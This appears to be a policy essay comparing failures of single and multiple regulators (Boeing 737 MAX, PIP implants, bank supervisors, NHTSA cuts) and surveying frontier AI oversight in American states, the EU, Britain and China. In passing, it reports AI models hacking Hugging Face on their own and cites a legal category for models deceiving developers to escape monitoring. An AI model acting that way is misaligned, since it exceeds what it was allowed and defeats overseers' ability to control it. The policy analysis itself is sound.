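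Epic, which sells medical records systems, supplied its Epic Sepsis Model to hospitals without FDA authorisation. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of American hospitals deployed the model, and that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Outside researchers discovered these failures after the model was in wide use. An FDA review before deployment might have caught them, although a 510(k) review based on stored data might not have.

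### From authorisation to use

Authorisation has not determined how much medical AI hospitals use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) examines 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023. It found claims for only 16 AI procedures, although the FDA had authorised several hundred AI devices. Most of these claims were for assessing coronary artery disease (67,306) or detecting eye damage from diabetes (15,097). Hospitals often buy imaging software without billing for it separately, so claims understate use, perhaps by a lot.

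The eye test is an example of the delay between authorisation and payment. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018, after a prospective trial with 900 patients in primary care clinics. A billing code took effect in 2021, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, set a national payment rate for 2022. Setting up payment therefore took longer than most FDA reviews. Even with payment in place, few of the about 38 million Americans with diabetes were getting the test this way.

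Software that doesn't go through FDA review can spread faster. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% used AI or other predictive models, and most of those hospitals got models from the supplier of their medical records system. Only 61% of the hospitals using models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. Congress or the FDA has often chosen not to regulate these programs, and the hospital's own checks are then the main safeguard.

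England's health service removed the payment obstacle in 2023 by setting aside £21 million for AI tools that help read chest scans and X-rays in 66 hospital trusts, but deployment was still delayed. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the trusts were not yet using the tools. Hospital staff had little time for the project, the software had to connect to old and varied computer systems, and some senior doctors worried about who would be responsible for its mistakes. The MHRA played no part in these delays because the tools already had regulatory clearance.

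## Capture and failure of a single regulator, and of many

The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's models make honest mistakes. Real regulators may also favour the companies they oversee, take orders from politicians, or lack the staff to do the job. A second regulator helps with some of these problems more than others.

### Four ways for a regulator to fail

The most familiar problem is that an official may go easy on a company that pays the agency's fees or might later offer the official a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

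Regulators can be captured without corruption when they depend on industry for information. Officials who want to judge properly but see only what the company provides may gradually adopt the company's view of what is safe.

Political direction means that elected officials tell the regulator what to decide or whom to leave alone. This may help a company, or voters who fear for their jobs. Democracies intend some political control of agencies.

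A regulator can fail simply because it lacks staff, skill or data. For years General Motors sold cars with ignition switches that could slip, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Its compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths. NHTSA considered investigating in 2007 but decided against it. Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) reports that the transport department's inspector general blamed poor data analysis, staffing and training, among other problems.

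Of the four, only payment or career incentives and dependence on industry's information count as capture in the usual sense. But when there is only one regulator, any of the four can cause errors or delays that affect everyone, because no other body can act in its place.

| Problem | What would document it | When a second regulator helps |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or career incentives | Decisions that favour whoever pays or hires | When the company cannot choose between the two |
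| Dependence on industry's information | Approvals that rest on claims nobody checked | When the second gathers its own evidence |
| Political direction | Orders, or decisions that change with the government | When the second answers to different politicians |
| Incapacity | Empty posts, missed deadlines, unread files | When the second has its own engineers |

### Theories of capture

Most later work on regulatory capture starts from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries obtain regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and money. Suppose a rule would give ten companies $50 million each and cost 100 million customers $10 each. The customers would lose twice as much in total as the companies gained, but only the companies would have enough at stake individually to lobby.

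Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, because heavy trucks took their freight, while farmers wanted high ones. States with more farm trucks tended to allow heavier vehicles, as did states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Established companies often want regulators to block new rivals, so capture can keep safe products out as well as let unsafe ones in. The theory predicts less capture by an industry when its opponents are also organised, as ride-hailing drivers were in Washington, D.C., or when its own members disagree.

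The effect of having more regulators depends on how their approvals combine. Suppose each of ten regulators is open to capture with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A company that needs all ten approvals will almost never find all ten regulators open to capture. If any one approval opens the whole market, there is a 65% chance that at least one regulator is open to capture, compared with 10% for a single national regulator.

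Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied regulators who would take a bribe to hide what they know about a firm. A government can prevent the bribe by paying the regulator at least as much for an honest report. Dividing the monitoring between two regulators can reduce what the government must pay, because neither knows how much the firm would pay for silence.

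In a simplified version, two tests can each reveal a defect in a car. Hiding a single defect is worth 4 to the maker, and hiding two is worth 10. A regulator who runs both tests and finds two defects can demand up to 10 to keep quiet. If two regulators run one test each, neither knows whether the other found a defect, so the most each can demand and be sure of a deal is 4. Together they can demand 8, so the government has to offer 8 for honest reports instead of 10.

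This advantage depends on regulators asking for bribes that the firm would accept in every case. It also disappears if the two regulators pool what they know and bargain with the firm together. Honest regulators facing a dishonest company should instead pool their information. California's DMV, for example, learned what Cruise had left out by talking to another agency. In Martimort's *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999), having two regulators reduces the profit a firm keeps from its private information, but also makes the outcome less efficient.

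The belief that local governments are easier to capture than national ones goes back to the *Federalist Papers* of 1787. Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000) examines it with a model of two-party elections. Informed voters choose by policy, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending, which a lobby of rich citizens pays for in return for favourable policies. Capture is the same at both levels if localities are identical, voters are equally informed at each level and the lobby is equally well organised at each. Changing these conditions one at a time gives different answers about which level is easier to capture.

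| Condition | Easier to capture |
|---|---|
| Voters know more about national politics than local politics | Local government |
| The lobby organises more easily in a small place | Local government |
| Local results are harder to predict than national ones | National government, because a lobby gives less to a party that may lose |
| Each locality is safe for one party, but the national race is close | Local government |
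| Some localities are much more unequal than others | National government is captured less than the most unequal localities and more than the most equal |

Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that whether local or national governments are more prone to capture varies with the place and the political system. Their model concerns elected governments, so it applies to regulators only through the politicians who appoint and direct them. Industry could plausibly capture the local government in a city whose largest employer builds robotaxis, but a strong taxi drivers' union might turn a city's government against them.

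### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banks allow a direct comparison of state and federal regulators. A bank with a state charter answers to both its state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. After a 1994 law, the two supervisors began taking turns examining most of these banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (*Inconsistent Regulators*, 2013) compared the ratings that the two gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the timetable determined which supervisor came, a bank could not arrange for a lenient examiner in a bad year.

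Examiners rate banks from 1, the best, to 5. Federal examiners gave worse ratings than state examiners, by about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, but only 45% of upgrades. A first federal examination worsened the average rating by about 0.07 points, and the next state examination reversed about 0.05 of that. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgment. The measured gap probably understates the real difference, because banks seem to have tidied their accounts before federal visits.

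State leniency was associated with worse outcomes. A bank was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress if the gap between its federal and state ratings had been one standard deviation larger. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. The researchers acknowledge that these patterns don't prove that leniency caused the failures, since weak local economies could produce both.

Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency, which suggests that state supervisors worried about what a crackdown would do to local jobs and credit. States with less money and fewer trained staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a job in banking. Concern for the local economy is a form of political pressure, and a shortage of staff is incapacity, so the state supervisors do not fit the usual picture of capture.

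National regulators can be lenient too, especially when companies can choose among them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous federal regulators had increased scrutiny of its property appraisals and criticised some of its loans. The Office was funded by fees from the banks it oversaw, and Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

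### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of a dominant national regulator is in aircraft certification. The FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

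The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when an external sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Late in development, Boeing raised the limit on tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known about the change.

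Both forms of capture were present. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, after a faulty sensor triggered the software. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In a risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

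| Date in March 2019 | Regulators' decisions |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX and Indonesia follows; the FAA says the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the EU's aviation agency ground it; the FAA says it has no basis to do so |
| 13 March | Canada grounds it, citing satellite tracking data; the United States follows hours later |

The early groundings probably prevented little harm. The MAX was making about 8,600 flights a week worldwide and had crashed about three times per million flights, so two more days of flying carried less than a 1% chance of another crash. The groundings had a larger effect on the FAA, which became the last major regulator to defend an aircraft it had certified. China had no better data than the FAA and acted on the similarity of the two accidents, before anyone had read the second aircraft's flight recorders.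 Its trade dispute with the United States gave observers a reason to suspect its motives, although the decision was right.

None of the other regulators grounded the aircraft in the 132 days between the crashes, because they had largely accepted the FAA's certification and were relying on the same account from Boeing and the FAA. Dozens of national authorities had the power to ground it, but their judgments were highly correlated.

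Other regulators made more difference afterwards. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly on 18 November 2020. The EU's agency examined the flight controls itself and took ten weeks longer. It also let pilots silence a false stall warning that had distracted the crews in both accidents. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, a delay that is harder to explain on safety grounds.

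Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, manufacturers face penalties for pressuring them, and companies must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The reforms did not fix Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA capped production, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA still relies on Boeing's staff because it is short of its own. Behm (2026), testifying to Congress on the inspector general's work, said that inspector shortages made it difficult for the agency to complete all its required inspections.

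### Breast implants and the certifier that the maker pays

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 or more women around the world. It had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that it chose and paid. PIP filled most of the implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits in advance, so employees had time to hide the silicone and the purchase records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

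FDA inspectors had visited the factory a decade earlier, in 2000, when PIP was selling a different, saline-filled implant in the United States. The agency sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing. The letter was public, but European authorities apparently did not act on it. Having several regulators did not help because none was responsible for reading the others' findings.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Neither court established that the fees had made the company's auditors lenient, and an announced visit by a government inspector could have failed in the same way. The law that took effect in 2021 requires an unannounced audit at least once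 every five years and generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same maker for more than three years in a row.

### The staff cuts of 2025

The American government cut staff at both NHTSA and the FDA in 2025, which tests how single regulators cope with political direction and lost capacity. NHTSA shrank from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). USAFacts reports 545 in May, 7.9% fewer than in 2012, before any company offered driverless rides to the public.

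NHTSA first laid off 4% of its staff, mostly recent hires, in February 2025. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (Shepardson, 2025) describes the layoff as part of a government-wide reduction. More than a quarter of the staff then took financial incentives to resign, according to *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (Insurance Journal, 2025). The transportation secretary said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees. *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules* (Burnett) reports that Jonathan Morrison, then the nominee to lead NHTSA, insisted the agency would lose no oversight capacity.

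The layoffs reached the team of about seven people that assessed automated driving. In an interview quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff*, an engineer who lost a job there said that very few people in the federal government could understand the safety case behind Tesla's vehicles, and that the number was now "almost nonexistent". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who criticized the cuts, said the automation office had four people at one point, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

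Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was leading the DOGE cost-cutting project while NHTSA had open investigations into Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology. This is a serious conflict of interest, but no public evidence shows that anyone chose those engineers for layoff to protect Tesla. Several members of the team were new to government, so a layoff of recent hires would have hit it hard in any case.

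*Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that federal auditors could not verify whether all DOGE employees had completed the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest. The incomplete records don't prove influence, but they prevent the government from ruling it out.

NHTSA's later conduct does not look like an effort to protect Tesla. It opened one new investigation in the administration's first two months and 28 from the second half of March through November 2025, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024, according to Sidley's *Open for Business*. In March 2026 it escalated an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance software after nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions, Newsday reported. But counts of investigations don't measure their depth, and a smaller staff may take longer to finish them. Recalls fell from 271 in the last quarter of 2024 to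 222 in the first quarter of 2025, but the law firm Reinhart, in *As Recalls Slow & Rulemaking Stalls*, found it hard to say why.

Staff cuts at NHTSA worsened an existing capacity problem. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules. By 2022 it had issued six, all of them late.

In February 2025 the government dismissed recently hired FDA device reviewers, including people who worked on AI software and on brain implants like those of Musk's company Neuralink. Within about a week it asked many of them to come back. In April it announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs, which it said would spare reviewers and inspectors. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, had objected to the February dismissals. Its objection fits poorly with a simple version of Stigler's theory, but companies that need approval before selling their devices have good reason to want enough reviewers.

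The FDA kept authorising AI devices after the cuts, but the number of authorisations cannot show whether its reviews became less careful. Ren and colleagues found that recalls typically come more than a year after authorisation, so problems with devices cleared in late 2025 would mostly appear in 2027.

### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla's Cybercab is a test case for all four problems at once. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it meets every federal standard. NHTSA opened an investigation with *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which covers an estimated 1,000 cars and is dated 3 September 2026, the day the service began in Austin. Condon (2026) reports in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that the agency announced the investigation the next day.

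Tesla has a lot to gain from certifying the Cybercab itself, because the cap on exempted vehicles would rule out its plan to build the car by the millions. Zoox also argued that it could certify its own vehicle before it sought an exemption, and its standoff with NHTSA lasted about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading of the rules, it will have penalised Zoox for giving in and seeking an exemption.

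The brake standard is a bigger legal obstacle for Tesla's Cybercab than the missing steering wheel, because the standard requires a foot control to activate the brakes. Morrison told Claims Journal that federal standards refer to steering wheels only indirectly. NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions, which the company had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for eight more weeks, received one more month, and marked its whole answer confidential.

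NHTSA has Tesla's answers, so it knows more than the public, but outsiders cannot check whether it is asking the right follow-up questions. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of a related weakness in a June letter, which cited a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety claims about its driver-assistance system and said the claims exposed dangerous gaps in the data NHTSA collects.

Political direction is harder to assess. The administration wants more driverless cars on the road, and NHTSA is working on eight changes to its standards, including one that would drop the brake pedal requirement. A Tesla executive said of the agency, "I feel like we have a partner there". But when NHTSA announced the audit, it said existing standards remain in force until it finishes the changes. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former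 acting head of the agency, who read the investigation as a sign of frustration with Tesla.

Changing an outdated rule is not capture, even if one company benefits most. Suspicion of capture would be more justified if NHTSA changed the rules and then closed the audit without publishing a finding on whether the first cars had complied. So far, there is a documented conflict of interest from 2025, the company has kept its evidence secret, and NHTSA has opened an investigation without stopping the cars.

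### How well the safeguards work

There is good evidence that disclosure changes how companies behave. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that one press release about serious violations of American workplace safety rules improved compliance at other workplaces as much as about 210 additional inspections would have. That is a large gain for an agency short of inspectors. Disclosure also lets outsiders check the regulator, so it matters that Tesla's entire file is confidential.

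Disclosure within government depends on auditors. The average inspector general's office in a cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to Newhouse's *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (2026). The transport department's inspector general issued 22 audits between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them of NHTSA, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Six months is too short to show neglect, but NHTSA had just lost nearly a third of its staff.

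**Rotation** works differently for people and for agencies. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. That supports the European limit on lead auditors. But new people know less. According to Behm's testimony, turnover among managers at one FAA office led to a loss of institutional knowledge and delayed action on an airline's maintenance problems. When whole agencies rotate, as American banks' supervisors do, the lenient agency can undo part of the strict one's work.

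Independent funding of auditors has the best experimental support. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. Short and her colleagues also found fewer reported violations when the factory paid for the audit.

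Industry fees need not have the effect they had in Gujarat. They provide nearly half of the FDA's budget, but a company that dislikes an FDA decision cannot take its fee to another agency, whereas a European device maker can choose another notified body.

Courts can get evidence that regulators lack, though usually years after the harm. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot software. The victims' lawyers had recovered crash data that the company said it could not find. Courts are less reliable at protecting an agency's capacity. In March 2025 federal judges ordered several departments to rehire recent hires they had dismissed, but the Supreme Court suspended one of those orders within a month.

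**A second body able to act** is the most expensive safeguard, and the bank study most clearly measures what it adds. Many state-chartered banks had simultaneous state and federal oversight until the supervisors began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks before and after the change. Once the supervisors alternated, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Their expenses also fell and their profits rose a little, so simultaneous supervision had been stricter but had cost the banks money. In the later years of alternation, they found no sign that banks made fewer loans under the tougher federal supervisors.

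## Who oversees frontier AI now, and what has been proposed

The United States has no equivalent of the FAA or even NHTSA for frontier AI. Federal experts test some models, but only when the developer agrees, and the binding safety rules come from states. The European Union gives one office authority over the most capable models across all member states. Britain relies on voluntary testing, and China reviews chatbots before the public can use them.

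### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The policy group Center Forward (2026) calls it one of the most significant AI regulations in the country. It covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority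 if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

In California, companies design and disclose their own safeguards and the state checks their claims, an approach Ziosi (2026) calls "trust but verify" in a report of that name. The state does not approve models or set technical limits on them. According to Brookings, a think tank, much of SB 53 writes into law what the largest companies already said they did. But a company that breaks its own published framework now also breaks the law. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise little, although the law limits how little they can promise by listing the subjects each framework must cover.

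California's law requires developers to report only four categories of critical incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In mid-2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, without OpenAI intending it. A similar break-in that injured nobody might not be reportable in California unless the model had also deceived its developer.

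New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, enacted in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original text differed a good deal from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two "neatly into alignment", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers and can write further rules under the Act. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

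Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315. Its disclosure and whistleblower provisions start on 1 January 2027, and its safety framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require routine outside audits of developers. The value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests.

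### Federal testing by consent

The main federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its staff test models under agreements with developers, write guidance, and publish evaluations, including some of Chinese models. CAISI cannot demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release.

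In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the order days later. Under voluntary review, companies may share more with testers who cannot punish them, and government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors do not. But a developer with something to hide can decline, and one that takes part can release the model whatever the testers find. The testers also depend on the company for access, which exposes them to regulatory capture through the information it provides.

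### The order against state AI laws

The White House has put more legal effort into limiting state rules than into writing federal ones. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which made it national policy to have a "minimally burdensome" framework for AI. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, attach conditions to federal funding and issue guidance on how existing federal statutes apply to AI. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the order does not itself displace any state law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the order named only one state law, Colorado's.

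On 9 January 2026 the attorney general created a task force to bring the lawsuits. Its founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists two main grounds for challenging state laws, that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. Both are difficult to apply to SB 53. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that could preempt it, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on pork sold in the state, although most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt expects the task force to rely partly on the First Amendment, arguing that disclosure rules compel companies to speak. Manatt considers the government's theories powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in practice.

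The first case concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe. It required companies to guard against bias when they used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it made companies prevent unintended disparities while exempting programmes meant to increase diversity.

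No court ruled on that argument. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the judge to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might change the law. The legislature repealed and replaced the law before it took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from the federal government and industry. They describe the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as much narrower, mainly requiring transparency about automated decisions.

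States have fared better in cases where judges have ruled. A federal court refused xAI an injunction against a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data, and the company appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In July, xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

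The judge in Minnesota refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on the constitutional question. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. None of these three cases concerns SB 53. Colorado's retreat shows that federal pressure can change a state's law without a court ruling against it.

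### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides supervision by type of product. National authorities oversee most uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has sole supervision of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act otherwise works much like European product-safety law, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* observes that general-purpose AI doesn't fit that approach because it is closer to a service than a product.

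Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's shortest reporting deadline is two days, for incidents that seriously disrupt critical infrastructure.

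These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the first date have until August 2027. The Commission can now:

- demand documents and information from the provider;
- test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- order the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
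- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU can fine a company with €20 billion in annual sales up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The company can challenge the EU fine before the bloc's Court of Justice.

The AI Office does not approve models before release, so the European system relies on action afterwards, as American car regulation does. The system has some protection against the office becoming a single point of failure, meaning a body whose errors affect everyone because no other body can act in its place. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. Neither can act against the model, so they help if the office misses something but not if it refuses to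 act. In December 2026 the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them.

### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science department, was founded in 2023 and employs some of the most experienced government testers in the world. It examines frontier models, sometimes before release, with the developers' agreement. It cannot license a model, demand access, impose a fine or order a withdrawal. The government has preferred to seek agreement on international principles before passing its own AI law. Parliament could quickly give the institute binding powers.

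Of these places, only China requires approval before release. Since 15 August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering the public generative AI that can influence public opinion. The regulator's provincial offices review applications first. Products that only use an already registered model can go through a simpler provincial process.

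The review has a different purpose from the Western laws. The first risk listed in a technical standard published in 2024 was content that violates "core socialist values". The standard required a developer to test its model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. A model could pass and still give useful help to someone building a weapon in a way the questions did not cover. The requirement applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company may use a model internally, or offer it only abroad, without registering it.

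| Body | What it can require | Can it test the model? | Fines | Can it stop a model? | Main powers from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No | January 2026 |
| New York | Much the same, with incident reports in 72 hours | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Disclosures, then a framework and audits | Through auditors | Civil penalties | No | January 2027 and 2028 |
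| CAISI (United States) | Nothing | With consent | None | No | Advisory since 2023 |
| AI Office (EU) | Documents, risk reduction, incident reports | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes | August 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Nothing | With consent | None | No | Advisory since 2023 |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Assessment and registration before public launch | Yes | Under several laws | Yes | August 2023 |

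### What Congress has considered

The American bills of 2026 differ most on whether states could keep their own rules. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that the draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law.

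Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering much the same topics as those California requires, including the risk that a model evades oversight during the company's internal use. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so the maximum for a month-long violation would be about thirty times California's maximum for a single violation.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Of the five regulatory powers, the draft would centralize the writing of standards and leave part of the enforcement with the states. Little of the protection in SB 53 would disappear at first, but states could not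 strengthen their rules for three years. That is a long time in a field where New York rewrote its law within three months of enacting it.

The three-year limit partly answers Buzbee's objection to ceilings, because the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing.

The distinction between development and use will be harder to apply. Colorado's new law on automated decisions regulates use and would probably survive, but a duty to report an incident after release could count as regulating either one. Critics of the draft told Roll Call that the provision would reach further in practice than its wording suggests.

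The Hugging Face incident then shifted attention to containment and emergency powers. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems shut down if it considers them capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced the same month. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

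Senators were discussing a bill that would strengthen federal powers and broadly override state law, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks were between John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers would have a legal duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

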